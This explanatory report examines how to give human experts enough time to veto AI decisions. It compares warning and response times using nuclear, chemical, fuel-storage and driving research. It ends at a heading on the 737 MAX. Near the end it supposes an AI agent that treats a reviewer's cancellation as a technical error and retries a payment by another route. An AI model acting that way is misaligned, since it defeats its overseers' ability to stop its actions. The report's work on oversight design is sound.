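# Giving human experts time to veto AI decisions: predictability, response times and stopping

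## What the requirement says and where it comes from

Many proposals for safe AI let the system plan, recommend and carry out actions, but allow a person to veto a particular action before it happens. A veto is of little use if it comes too late, so some proposals also require the system's decisions to be foreseeable early enough for a competent human to understand and veto them. Anyone who writes this requirement into a rule, or builds a system to meet it, needs to know exactly what it means.

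Suppose a program pays a household's bills. On Monday it notifies the owner that it will pay a plumber €1,400 on Wednesday at noon. The owner can veto this payment, and the electricity bill will still be paid as usual. A veto is a human decision that prevents or cancels one particular action. The owner can also stop the program by switching it off. A stop is a command that ends or suspends the system's operation as a whole, so it holds up the electricity bill too, and it may do nothing about money that has already left the bank. The point of no return is the last moment at which an intervention can still prevent the harm, which in this example is when the bank releases the money.

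The owner can set the program up in two ways. With a human in the loop, the system acts only after a person approves, while with a human on the loop, it acts unless a person objects. If the owner goes on holiday and reads no messages, the plumber waits for the money under the first setup but has it by Wednesday afternoon under the second, whether or not the work was any good. What a system does when no person has answered in time is its default on silence.

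### Four conditions

The requirement contains four conditions, and a veto fails if any one of them fails:

1. People can foresee the decision before the system carries it out.
2. A competent person learns of it.
3. That person has time to judge it.
4. The veto takes effect, so that the action does not happen.

Each can fail on its own. The program might pay bills without announcing them. It might send the announcement to an address the owner never checks, or to a teenager who doesn't know whether the plumber came. The message might arrive two minutes before noon, but the owner needs an hour to reach the plumber and ask about the invoice. Or the owner might press "cancel" in time and find that the bank had already accepted the order.

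The Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that crashed twice within five months, had flight-control software called MCAS that relied on a single sensor. Pilots could switch to manual control, but their manual did not mention MCAS and nobody had trained them in the override. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) attributes both omissions to the designers' belief that the system could not fail.

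Kandul and colleagues (2023) argue that human control of AI requires a certain level of predictability, but they find no agreement among researchers on what level is enough. They also warn that people will be inclined to accept less predictability when a more predictable system performs worse. If a rule requires "predictable" decisions without specifying how predictable, whoever builds the system makes that choice.

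*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), a practical guide to rating AI systems for risk, has a similar list of four. The first is how long the AI component takes to have a significant effect, to the nearest order of magnitude (minutes, hours or days). The second is how well people can see into the system, from 0 for a complete black box to 5 for one whose workings anyone can follow. The third is how many hours a day an operator spends watching when nothing seems wrong. The fourth is the ease of correcting a failure, which is high if a backup can take over quickly and low if nothing can replace the AI. These ratings describe the chance of catching a failure that has already begun. The veto requirement is stricter, because the person must know about the action before it starts and must also be competent to judge it, and the guide has no rating for competence.

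The last condition, that the veto takes effect, separates a veto from much of what is called human oversight. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) criticize regulation, including the EU's AI Act, for using "oversight" and "control" loosely. In their terms, control works before or during operation and aims to prevent failures, while oversight either reviews what a system has done or belongs to policy and governance. Oversight can prevent harm only if it is backed by some form of control. For example, a person alerted to an anomaly by a detector still needs a means of intervening. A veto is control in this sense. A monthly review of the payment log may well uncover fraud, but it is not control because it happens after the payments are made.

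Institutions can also prevent an objection from having any effect. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on the companies developing the most advanced AI, observes that at most laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything. An outside expert who foresaw a bad decision a month ahead and fully understood it would therefore still have no veto. The paper sets out three tests of meaningful human control: authority to intervene inside the organisation, independent oversight from outside it, and time to use either while intervention can still change the outcome.

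### Wiener's argument of 1960

In a Chicago lecture in December 1959, Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), raised the worry that people may not have time to intervene in a machine's decisions. *Science* printed an adapted version in May 1960 as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*.

Wiener began by disputing the popular assumption that people can interfere with a machine whenever they like because nothing can come out of it that they have not put in. His counterexample was the checkers programs of the time. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such a program could beat the person who had programmed it, and its tactics could be quite unforeseen. The example proves less than Wiener wanted, because a checkers program that surprises its maker still waits for its opponent to move,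 and anyone can turn it off in the meantime. Surprise leads to loss of control only when the machine also acts too fast for people to intervene, and most of Wiener's argument is about speed.

Wiener granted that people may be able to understand any machine they build "sooner or later", but they may not do so until long after it has finished its task, when criticism can no longer change anything. People can also react too slowly, as when a car hits a wall before the driver can take in the danger and brake. In this way, Wiener wrote, "our effective control of our machines may be nullified". His remedy was for people's understanding of a machine to develop in step with its performance.

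Wiener thought even a working off switch was not enough, because people act on feedback and need to know what a machine is doing before they can choose when to intervene. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have perfectly good muscles and motor nerves, but cannot stand up because the brain gets no feedback from the limbs about their position. Wiener said this could be as disabling as paralysis. He saw much the same problem for the operator of a machine that handles data faster than anyone can follow, because "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

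In one of his examples, a bottle factory runs at maximum output, and its owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The owner could have halted the factory on any day of those six months if the news had arrived. Signs of trouble must reach a person before the damage is beyond repair, and a process that takes half a year can fail that test as easily as one that takes half a second. In modern terms, the response time has to fit inside the warning time. Warning time runs from the first usable sign of a coming action to its point of no return, and response time covers everything people must do between that sign and an effective veto.

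Wiener offered reasoning and analogies but no measurements, and he gave no figure for how long a person needs to intervene. He added that when nobody can intervene because the action is too fast and irrevocable, people had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really want. Without the interruption that the veto requirement relies on, the case for letting some machines act alone depends on getting that purpose right beforehand.

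### Partial versions in later work

Later writers on the danger of AI escaping human control took up parts of this. Whitby and Oliver (2000), in *How To Avoid A Robot Takeover*, thought a machine takeover was possible but not probable. They said the obvious precautions included failsafe mechanisms, ethical programming and, "perhaps most importantly, humans as final arbiters in decision making". That last precaution gives a person the final decision but doesn't address whether the person would have time to make it. They also advised against connecting such machines to the world without good reason and confidence. Following this advice would at least reduce the number of actions that anyone has to veto.

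*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) surveys proposals for controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at or above the human level across a wide variety of domains. Sotala and Yampolskiy argued that as machines become more autonomous, people will have fewer opportunities to intervene in time and will have to rely on the machines to choose well. They cited the "flash crash" of 2010, when rapid automated trading contributed to a sudden plunge in the stock market before human supervisors could react.

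They also doubted that giving people the formal final say would help much. People who receive advice from a powerful system may lack "the time, opportunity, motivation, intelligence, or confidence" to verify it, and allowing more time directly addresses only the first of these. The table of proposals at the end of the survey has no entry for decisions that people can foresee and veto, but two ideas in the text come close. The first is that an AGI that valued short-term gains far above long-term ones would plan less far ahead and so be more predictable, though Sotala and Yampolskiy note that it could still reach a distant goal through a series of short steps. The second is that programmers could require an AGI to consult people extensively while it improves itself.

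### Ten levels of automation

Engineers had meanwhile developed terms for describing how people and computers divide work. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a scale of ten levels, from full human control to full computer control. The most commonly cited version is in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). Its levels, in paraphrase, are:

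| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a restricted time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
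| 9 | Acts, and itself decides whether to inform the person |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person |

Level 5 is the human in the loop. If the reviewer doesn't respond, the system waits, so a slow reviewer causes delay and a rushed one can leave the decision pending. This is safe as long as waiting is harmless, as it is with a plumber's invoice but not with a car heading towards a wall. Approval can also become a formality. Manheim and Homewood describe systems in which a person's only job is to approve a result the system has already determined, which provides little more than "a veneer of human oversight".

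At level 6, the human is on the loop and has a restricted time to veto. The system proceeds if the human does not respond, so any delay in noticing, reading or understanding the decision makes the action more likely to go ahead. The scale does not fix the length of the restricted time. Five seconds and five days both count as level 6, and a designer can meet the definition with a period too short for any human to reach a judgement. Some weapons already come close to that. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite a Human Rights Watch report on defences against incoming missiles and rockets, whose operators have seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. They also report that the US military wanted to move the operators of armed robots from "in the loop" to "on the loop". Operators would no longer give an explicit order before a robot could use lethal force, but would supervise and intervene if something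 went wrong.

From level 7 upwards, the person learns of an action only afterwards, if at all. Someone may still be able to undo it, but the person has had no chance to judge it beforehand.

The scale has had many critics. Sheridan, one of its creators, remarked in 2000 that readers had taken the level descriptions "more seriously than were expected". The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, judged the levels unproductive as a roadmap for development. Shneiderman objects that a single line from human to computer control makes every gain in automation look like a loss of human control, when a good design can offer plenty of both. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided automation into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system can then sit at different levels for different stages. The bill-paying program may read and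 sort invoices by itself and still need approval before any money moves. The scale is more useful for drafting a veto requirement when it is applied to each action separately, because a single level for the whole product hides how much control people have over the most important step.

A veto also requires a separate decision that a person can reject. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) distinguishes AI that decides case by case, as in fraud detection, insurance claims or warehouse orders, from AI that controls something continuously, such as a car, an aircraft or a smart home. A person can reject decisions about claims or orders one at a time, but steering doesn't divide into separate decisions, so people instead intervene by interrupting the system for a while, taking over the controls manually, or changing a rule or threshold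 that governs what it does next.

Manheim and Homewood attribute much of the trouble with the levels to what the scale leaves out. They refer to military strategist John Boyd's model of decision-making, in which a person observes, orients, decides and acts. The levels cover who decides and who acts, but the failures that critics report, such as operators losing track of the situation or trusting the machine too much, occur mostly in orienting, the work of making sense of what is going on. For example, two level 6 systems may both allow sixty seconds for a veto, yet one reviewer may understand the proposed action in ten seconds while the other is still working out what it means when the time runs out.

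## Working out how much warning a person needs

Whether sixty seconds is long enough for a veto depends on the harm and on the steps needed before the veto takes effect. Designers can work backwards from the harm by finding its point of no return, adding up the time each step of a veto takes, and comparing the total with the warning time. They need to name the harm specifically enough to identify that point, for example as "money the company cannot get back" rather than "a bad payment".

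### The time condition

Suppose the first usable sign of an action appears at time *s* and the point of no return is at time *p*. If people need *R* minutes to respond, the action stops at *s* + *R*. The veto works only if *s* + *R* ≤ *p*, which is the same as *p* − *s* ≥ *R*. The left side is the warning time and the right side is the response time. The steps in the response follow one another, so their durations add up. The designer then adds a margin for whatever the estimates have missed:

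> warning time ≥ detection + notification + understanding + decision + transmission + halting + margin

| Term | Starts when | Ends when |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The first usable sign appears | A monitor or a person registers it |
| Notification | Someone or something has registered the sign | The alert reaches a person competent to judge it |
| Understanding | The alert arrives | That person knows what the system is about to do and what would follow |
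| Decision | The person understands the case | The person has chosen whether to veto |
| Transmission | The person gives the command | The command reaches whatever can carry it out |
| Halting | The command arrives | The action has actually stopped |

The margin is spare time with no start or end of its own, so a design that routinely uses it up has no margin. If two steps overlap, for example because software prepares a summary while the alert is on its way, adding both times overstates how much warning the person needs. The designer should count only the slowest chain of steps in which each must wait for the one before.

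### Finding the point of no return

The point of no return often comes before anyone can see the harm. To find it, the designer lists the available interventions and works out when each one stops working. Suppose an agent (an AI system that uses tools to take actions over many steps) signs a contract on Monday that obliges a company to pay a supplier on Friday. A manager who vetoes Friday's payment doesn't save the money, because the company still owes it. The point of no return was the signature, so a reviewer who watches only payments gets no warning. If the contract allows cancellation within two days, the point of no return moves to Wednesday, but only for someone who knows about that clause.

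Designers of fuel tanks can make the same mistake. In 2005 a petrol tank at the Buncefield oil depot in England overflowed and the vapour exploded. A group of British regulators and fuel companies later produced *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, which works through where to set the alarms on such tanks. Two of its example tanks are each 20 metres high, hold 10,000 cubic metres and fill at up to 1,200 cubic metres an hour. On the tank with a fixed roof, the limit is the top of the wall. The other tank has a second roof that floats on the fuel, and this roof hits a stiffening bar when the fuel is still half a metre below the top. At full flow that half metre takes twelve and a half minutes to fill, so a designer who considered only spills would set the second tank's point of no return that much too late.

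### A worked example: payments

Suppose an agent pays a company's suppliers, and each payment becomes final 15 minutes after the agent submits it. The first usable sign is the submission, so the warning time is 15 minutes. A monitor takes 2 minutes to flag an unusual payment, and the alert takes 1 minute to reach a reviewer in the finance department. The reviewer needs 25 minutes to read the invoice and decide. Cancelling takes 5 minutes, including the time to send the command and stop the payment.

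The response time is therefore 33 minutes. With a 7-minute margin, the company needs 40 minutes of warning, which is 25 minutes more than the design gives. Even a reviewer who makes no mistakes will try to cancel a payment 18 minutes after it has become final.

The company could get an earlier warning by having the agent announce each payment at least 25 minutes before submitting it. This raises the warning time to 40 minutes, as long as the agent then makes the payment it announced.

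Faster review alone can't close the gap, because detection, notification, cancelling and the margin already take up all 15 minutes of warning time. Even giving up the company's margin would leave only 7 minutes for a review that takes 25.

The company or its bank could also meet the condition by holding every payment for 40 minutes before making it final. Most suppliers would hardly notice the delay, but a payment that has to arrive within 15 minutes would be late. The company can also combine remedies. If clearer case files cut reading and deciding to 10 minutes, the time needed falls to 25 minutes, and the company has to gain only 10 more minutes by announcing payments earlier or making them final later.

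### Why an average is not enough

Response times vary, so a warning time based on the average will often be too short. Suppose the 33 minutes in the payments example are a mean, and that response times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 minutes. With exactly 33 minutes of warning, half of all vetoes come too late. With the 7-minute margin added, about a quarter are still late. For 95 vetoes out of 100 to arrive in time, the company needs about 49 minutes of warning before it adds any margin. One veto in twenty still fails, which may be tolerable for an office supplies payment but not for a transfer of the company's entire cash reserve. The percentile should depend on how bad the harm is and how often people will need the veto.

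The 95th percentile of the total response time is generally not the sum of the 95th percentiles of each step. For example, two steps might each average 10 minutes, with a standard deviation of 3 minutes. The 95th percentile of each is about 15 minutes, and these add up to 30. If the steps vary independently, a slow first step is often followed by an ordinary second one, so the 95th percentile of the total is only about 27 minutes. If both steps slow down together, for instance because it is three in the morning, the 95th percentile of the total is about 30 minutes.

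Adding the 95th percentiles of the steps can also give a dangerously low figure. Suppose notification takes 1 minute in 96 cases out of 100 and 20 minutes in the other 4, when the reviewer's phone is off, and cancelling follows the same pattern because the bank's system is sometimes down. The 95th percentile of each step is 1 minute, so the sum is 2 minutes. But the chance that at least one step takes 20 minutes is nearly 8 percent, so the 95th percentile of the total is 21 minutes.

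The safer method is to time the whole chain, from first sign to halt, over many trials and take the percentile from those totals. Where that isn't possible, designers can simulate the chain. *Safety-related operator actions*, a 1984 report from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, proposed a simulation model for nuclear operators that gives a probability distribution of the time to complete an action correctly. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance for reviewing plant designs (NRC, 2016) compares the time available with the time that crews take in a simulator. The crews' mean time must not exceed the designers' estimate, and every crew's time, with the margin added, must be shorter than the time available. If the gap between available and required time is small, for instance under 30 minutes, the designers should check their estimate by at least two methods.

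Warning time also varies, and the designer needs to plan for the shortest warnings. If some of the agent's payments become final in 15 minutes and others in 10 seconds, a review process timed for the 15-minute payments will be too slow to stop the 10-second ones.

### Alarms in chemical plants

Chemical engineers call their version of this interval the process safety time. *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time* (Akintoye and Harrow, 2016) quotes the definition in IEC 61511, an international standard for safety systems in the process industries. It is the time between a failure in the process or its control system and the hazardous event that follows if the safety function doesn't act. To calculate it, engineers must know the equipment's limits and how fast the process will approach them.

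Akintoye and Harrow then calculate the interval by dividing the difference between the dangerous value and the alarm setting by the rate of change. This starts the interval at a different moment, the alarm, and so leaves out the time between the failure and the alarm. In one of their scenarios, the liquid in the base of a distillation column normally stands at 33 percent, the alarm sounds at 20 percent and danger begins at 5 percent. If the level falls steadily, nearly half the time between the failure and danger has passed when the alarm sounds.

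The available time and the response time can both be measured from the alarm. The error is to measure the available time from the failure and the response time from the alarm. The terminology makes this mistake easy. EEMUA, a British association of industrial equipment users, publishes a widely used guide to alarm systems. Its glossary defines *Alarm Response Time* as the time between the process becoming abnormal and the start of the alarm, which this report counts as detection. *Operator Response Time* runs from the alarm to the moment when someone must act to prevent the consequences. It is therefore the time the operator has, whereas "response time" in this report is the time people take.

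Akintoye and Harrow cite an EEMUA recommendation that operators have at least 20 to 30 minutes to respond to a safety alarm. They modelled three failures in a plant that makes para-xylene, an industrial chemical, and in each the time available was well below that minimum. They concluded that an alarm could not count as an effective layer of protection in any of them.

The fuel storage guidance divides the operator's task into observing the alarm, diagnosing the problem, planning a response and acting. The operator must finish all four before the process goes "beyond the point of no return". The guidance warns that planners often find the right response obvious and so allow too little time for it. It advises them to consider new operators, and experienced ones who have never seen the alarm before. If an operator can't decide without asking a supervisor, planners should be cautious about relying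 on the alarm at all. Unless designers make a formal assessment, the guidance requires them to assume that the alarm and the operator together will fail at least once in every ten times they are needed.

In the same guidance, halting time ends when the flow stops. The designers of the fixed-roof tank allow two minutes from the activation of its automatic shutdown until fuel has completely stopped flowing in, including time for an operator to close a second valve if the first one fails. In two minutes at full flow, 40 cubic metres enter the tank and raise the level by 8 centimetres, so the shutdown has to trigger at 19.92 metres. An earlier alarm at 19.72 metres gives the operator five minutes to stop the flow before the level reaches that trigger. In another example, a company without automatic shutdown timed its emergency exercises and adopted a conservative figure of ten minutes for every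 tank. A designer who stopped counting when the operator pressed the button would set the alarm too high, because fuel keeps entering while the valve closes.

In the payments example, measuring from when the alert reaches the reviewer leaves out 3 minutes, and measuring only until the reviewer presses "cancel" leaves out 5. The 7-minute margin covers either mistake but not both. A company that made both would think it needed 32 minutes of warning, and if it arranged exactly that much, its vetoes would take effect one minute too late.

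### The 30-minute rule in nuclear plants

Nuclear engineers have argued for decades about how soon after a fault a design may depend on its operators. The American Nuclear Society wrote a standard on the question, ANSI/ANS-58.8. Designers used the 1984 edition, *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions*, to decide whether an operator could take a particular safety action or an automatic system had to. The 1994 edition, *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions*, sets minimum times that a design must provide before its safety analysis may count on an operator. The society did not intend these times as predictions of how long operators take. The current edition, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), covers how to identify, calculate, validate and track the time limits for manual actions.

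Many regulators use a simpler rule, under which a nuclear plant should need no human intervention for about 30 minutes after a fault. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, explains the rule. It also cites the International Atomic Energy Agency, which suggests 30 minutes as a possible minimum for actions in the control room and 60 minutes for actions elsewhere on the site, where someone may have to walk to a valve.

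The 30-minute figure is a design principle, based on the premise that people are most likely to make mistakes just after something goes wrong, when they face many alarms and don't yet understand the situation. ONR says the figure doesn't come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need, which would differ from one event and one plant to another. *Item B-17*, from the American regulator NRC, used a similar idea. It assumed that trained operators fail about once in 100 attempts in the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later, compared with about once in 10,000 for automatic controls. NRC made these assumptions for a cost estimate that it called very uncertain. It had opened the item in 1978 to develop a time criterion for operators, and closed it in 2000 without any new requirement because it judged that better training, simulators and emergency procedures had dealt with the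 concern.

ONR's method for checking a design follows the same logic as the time condition. Engineers work out the last moment at which the safety system can start and still bring the plant to a safe state. They then estimate when the operators will have detected the fault, diagnosed it and planned a response. The analysis may assume that operators begin to act only after they have reached that stage and at least 30 minutes have passed since the first indication. The operators must finish before the last moment for starting the system. That moment already allows for the time the plant takes to respond, so the time for halting must not be counted again in the operators' share, although either way of counting works if it includes halting exactly once.

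The regulators also disagree about when the half-hour starts. ONR counts from the moment the plant alerts the operator, while the association of Western European nuclear regulators counts from the event that caused the trouble. ONR notes that these moments often nearly coincide, but if instruments take 5 minutes to reveal a fault, the European rule guarantees the operator only 25 minutes to think.

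ONR accepts shorter times for some tasks. For example, a crane driver can respond to an alarm in less than 30 minutes because the driver is already at the controls, the possible faults are few and clear, and the right response is always to stop the crane. A reviewer judging an AI agent's unfamiliar plan has almost none of these advantages.

### Fault times in cars

In the car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, the corresponding interval is the fault tolerant time interval. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues, 2024) cites its definition as the minimum time from a fault in an electrical or electronic system to a possible hazardous event. The vehicle's own safety mechanisms must detect the fault and react within that interval, which does not include time for a person to understand the fault and decide what to do. The standard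 deals with the driver separately, by rating each hazard partly on whether the people involved could control it.

The word "minimum" matters because the same fault leaves less time on a crowded motorway than on an empty road, and the design has to work on the motorway. The start of the interval is usually easy to establish, since test engineers can inject a fault and record the moment, but the end is harder. Jones and colleagues report that engineers currently rely on subjective judgement to decide when a hazardous event begins. They propose calculating a danger score from 0 to 100 based on distance, speed, visibility and similar factors, and treating the event as having begun when the score crosses a threshold. That makes the measurement repeatable, but people must still choose the threshold. According to *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019),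 the standard also requires engineers to divide the interval among the parts of the system but gives very little guidance on how. Someone writing a veto requirement for AI faces the same difficulties in deciding when the harm begins and how to divide the time before it.

### Where the analogy with learning systems fails

The arithmetic of these rules applies to AI systems, but with different numbers, partly because the industrial rules start timing at a fault or other abnormal event. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) covers hazards caused by malfunctions and excludes the system's nominal performance. An agent can pay a convincing but fraudulent invoice while every component works as intended, so there may be no fault to start timing from. The designer has to start from something else, such as the agent's announcement of what it is about to do, and most announcements will concern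 good actions. A plant operator who hears a well-designed alarm knows that something needs doing, but a reviewer of AI decisions usually has to find out first whether anything is wrong. Understanding the situation therefore takes up a larger and less predictable share of the available time.

Physical processes also have speed limits that engineers can calculate, such as the rate at which pumps can fill a tank. But an AI agent might spend an hour reading invoices and then submit a hundred payments in a second, and a new version of the model might skip the hour of reading. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists several features of AI that make human oversight harder than it was in older industries, including: greater initiative, which produces new kinds of anomaly; opaque and probabilistic behaviour; dependence between several agents; and performance that drifts over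 time. Each of these can invalidate a warning time measured last month, so the company should repeat the measurement whenever the model, its tools or its permissions change.

Halting an AI agent is also less certain than stopping fuel by closing a valve. If a reviewer cancels an agent's payment, the agent may treat the cancellation as a technical error and try again by another method. Halting then isn't complete until every route to the same payment is closed, and the 5 minutes in the example may be far too short.

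The NRC advises considering automation when operators can't act in time. That is reasonable in a power station, where engineers have worked out in advance what the protective action should be. A company whose reviewers are too slow could let software block suspicious payments, but someone would first have to define which payments count as suspicious. If the company could do that reliably, it would have much less need for an expert with a veto.

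## How long people take to understand and respond

The nuclear half-hour and the 20 to 30 minutes for a chemical alarm are allowances, not measured response times. Researchers have measured response times in detail for drivers who take over from an automated car, where one person responds to one event and instruments can time both the event and the response to a fraction of a second. A driver's judgement is simpler than most of those a reviewer of AI decisions has to make, so the driving figures are more useful for showing what slows people down than for setting a reviewer's time limit.

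### Drivers taking over from automation

In a typical experiment, a volunteer sits in a driving simulator and reads or watches a film while the car drives itself. When the car meets a situation it can't handle, such as a broken-down vehicle blocking the lane, a sound or light signals the driver to take over. The takeover time runs from that signal, or from the event itself if there is no signal, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button.

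*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collected 520 mean takeover times from 129 such studies. The average was 2.72 seconds, but the means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. At 130 km/h, a car covers about 98 metres in 2.72 seconds and about 715 metres in 19.79 seconds. The longest time came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they had little reason to hurry. Drivers in another experiment, who only had to brake when they saw a bright red stop sign, took 0.87 seconds on average.

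Urgency explains much of this range. The average was 2.25 seconds in highly urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in the least urgent ones. Zhang and colleagues distinguish how fast drivers can intervene from how fast they are motivated to intervene. Drivers with time to spare check their mirrors or adjust their seating position first. Response times therefore depend partly on the deadline, and a company that times its reviewers without a deadline may find them slower than they could be.

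In some studies that compared two conditions directly, holding a phone or tablet added 1.33 seconds to the mean takeover time. Age made no consistent difference. Drivers were one second faster the second time they had to take over than the first. This practice effect matters for a veto because most of these experiments tested each volunteer under several conditions, while a reviewer may face a truly dangerous decision only once.

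The averages may also be too low because drivers who never reacted had no takeover time to include in the mean. In *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation*, Soares, Lobo and colleagues (2021) also found shorter times in simpler experiments, with basic simulators and no distracting second task. Only eight of the 36 studies they reviewed reported how many drivers crashed.

Results from real cars can differ a good deal from those in simulators. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*. They also cite 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, from which they calculated an average time of 1.14 seconds, less than half the figure from the mostly simulated studies.

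### The slow responders

Liang and colleagues report that takeover times are typically right-skewed, meaning that most drivers respond fairly quickly but a few take much longer. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, has this shape. Zhang and colleagues found that it fitted the mean times from individual studies better than an ordinary bell curve did.

Suppose individual response times are lognormal with a median *m* of 2.5 seconds and a spread σ of 0.6 on the logarithmic scale. These values are invented. The mean is *m* × exp(σ²/2), which is 3.0 seconds. A percentile is *m* × exp(*z*σ), where *z* is 1.645 for the 95th and 2.326 for the 99th. The table compares the results with those of a bell curve that has the same mean and standard deviation.

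| | Lognormal | Bell curve | Distance at 130 km/h (lognormal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 2.5 s | 3.0 s | 90 m |
| Mean | 3.0 s | 3.0 s | 108 m |
| 95th percentile | 6.7 s | 6.2 s | 242 m |
| 99th percentile | 10.1 s | 7.6 s | 365 m |

The two curves nearly agree at the 95th percentile, but at the 99th the bell curve underestimates the response time by 2.5 seconds. A designer who relied on the bell curve and allowed 7.6 seconds would expect 1 percent of drivers to respond too late, when about 3 percent would. The bell curve also gives about 6 percent of drivers a negative response time, which is impossible.

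The standard deviation in this example is two-thirds of the mean, slightly more than in the experiments that Liang and colleagues tabulate, where it is between about a quarter and six-tenths. Even a well-fitted curve may not describe the worst cases. Zhang and colleagues warn that accidents may come from extreme response times, such as those of a driver who has fallen asleep, and that their averages cannot show how much time is safe.

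### How much time to allow

In driving research, the time budget is how long a car gives its driver to take control. It corresponds to the warning time for a veto. Liang and colleagues define it as the predicted takeover time plus a buffer, and propose that the car adjust it to the driver and the situation. The car would ask a distracted driver in heavy traffic to take over earlier than an attentive driver on an empty road.

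Many experiments give distracted drivers 7 seconds to take over, but some researchers doubt that this is enough. Liang and colleagues tabulated studies that recommend between 5 and 15 seconds. When they subtracted the takeover times from the recommended times, the average buffer was 6.00 seconds, more than twice the average takeover time of 2.65 seconds.

Liang and colleagues end the takeover time at the driver's first deliberate steering or braking input, when the car is still heading for the obstacle, so the driver needs part of the buffer to complete the manoeuvre. In the time condition for a veto, the buffer therefore has to cover both halting and the margin.

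More warning also makes people slower to respond, but by less than the extra time they gain. In one study in the review, researchers raised the time budget from 3 to 15 seconds, and drivers' mean takeover time rose from 2.07 to 3.08 seconds, which left them about 11 more seconds after taking over.

Liang and colleagues nevertheless propose that too much warning can do harm. In their account, the outcome improves as the time budget grows beyond the predicted takeover time, peaks, and then slowly gets worse. Drivers overreact or crash when the budget is very short, but when it is very long they may become less alert, or mistake the early request for a false alarm and ignore it.

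The rising half of this curve has better support than the falling half. Liang and colleagues count comfort and efficiency as part of the outcome, and expect safety to stay high after the peak. They have not quantified the curve and recommend simulator experiments to do so. The best time budget also depends on what researchers ask. In one study, elderly drivers preferred 45 seconds to 15. If a company holds a payment for two days, the reviewer may put the case aside and forget it, a comparable danger that experiments lasting seconds cannot measure.

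Anyone who sets a single time limit for all responders, as regulators do with the minimum transition time for automated lane keeping, has to decide how many slow ones to accommodate.

### Taking the wheel and understanding the road

A driver can grip the wheel without knowing what is happening on the road. In *What determines the take-over time?*, Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf (2015) tested this with 89 drivers in a simulator. The drivers worked on a visually demanding task while the car drove itself, and cameras recorded how often and how long they looked at the road. The car then came upon a broken-down vehicle, leaving 4.9 to 6.6 seconds before a collision.

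Zeeb and colleagues sorted the drivers into three risk groups by where they had been looking. The high-risk drivers reacted later and more often did the wrong thing, but they got their hands and feet into position as quickly as the others. The researchers concluded that takeover time depends more on thinking than on movement.

In a second experiment, *Is take-over time all that matters?* (2016), Zeeb and colleagues tested 79 drivers. While the car drove itself, 68 of them wrote an email, read a news article or watched a video, and the other 11 had no other task. In the main test, the lane markings faded in a bend and the drivers had 4 seconds to take over before the automation switched itself off. A gust of wind then pushed the car sideways for 10 seconds.

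The distracted drivers put their hands on the wheel about as quickly as the attentive ones, but some of them then steered less accurately. Attentive drivers strayed an average of 20 centimetres from the centre of the lane, compared with 28 for news readers and 29 for video watchers. These differences were 0.88 and 0.94 standard deviations, both large effects by the usual convention. An extra 8 or 9 centimetres is not dangerous in itself, but it shows that drivers who take the wheel equally quickly can differ in how well they control the car.

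With only 11 attentive drivers, the experiment could have missed a modest difference in how quickly people reached for the wheel. Among drivers who intervened before the 4 seconds ran out, video watchers did take longer, at 3.02 seconds compared with 1.86 for attentive drivers.

The drivers' sense of distraction was a poor guide to how well they steered. They rated email the most distracting of the three tasks and video the least, but those watching video steered worse than the attentive drivers, and the researchers found no such effect for email. A reviewer may likewise feel fully attentive when they are not.

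Later in the same drive, the lane ended at a construction site, and the car began to slow down about a kilometre beforehand. Thirty-six percent of the attentive drivers took over before the car asked them to, but none of the news readers did. The attentive drivers took over an average of 414 metres before the end of the lane, compared with 154 metres for the news readers. People who are already following events can use earlier signs, which gives them more warning time in the same situation.

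Drivers also need time to settle after they take over. In the simulator study *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, drivers' steering kept changing for about 8 seconds, and their skin conductance, a sign of stress or arousal, was still changing at 12 seconds. The earlier experiments the study reviewed gave drivers an average of 6 seconds' warning, so some drivers may still have been settling when they reached the hazard.

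Giving people information before they have to act can help them respond. In *When there is no rush to take over* (2026), 32 drivers had to take over driving before leaving a motorway. Those who received the request in three stages (information, then a warning, then a command) responded faster and were better prepared than those who received a single request.

The time a reviewer takes to open a case or press a button measures only the physical response. A reviewer can reject a payment in five seconds without reading the invoice. To measure understanding, the company has to check whether the decision was right.

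### The response time Boeing assumed for the 737 MAX

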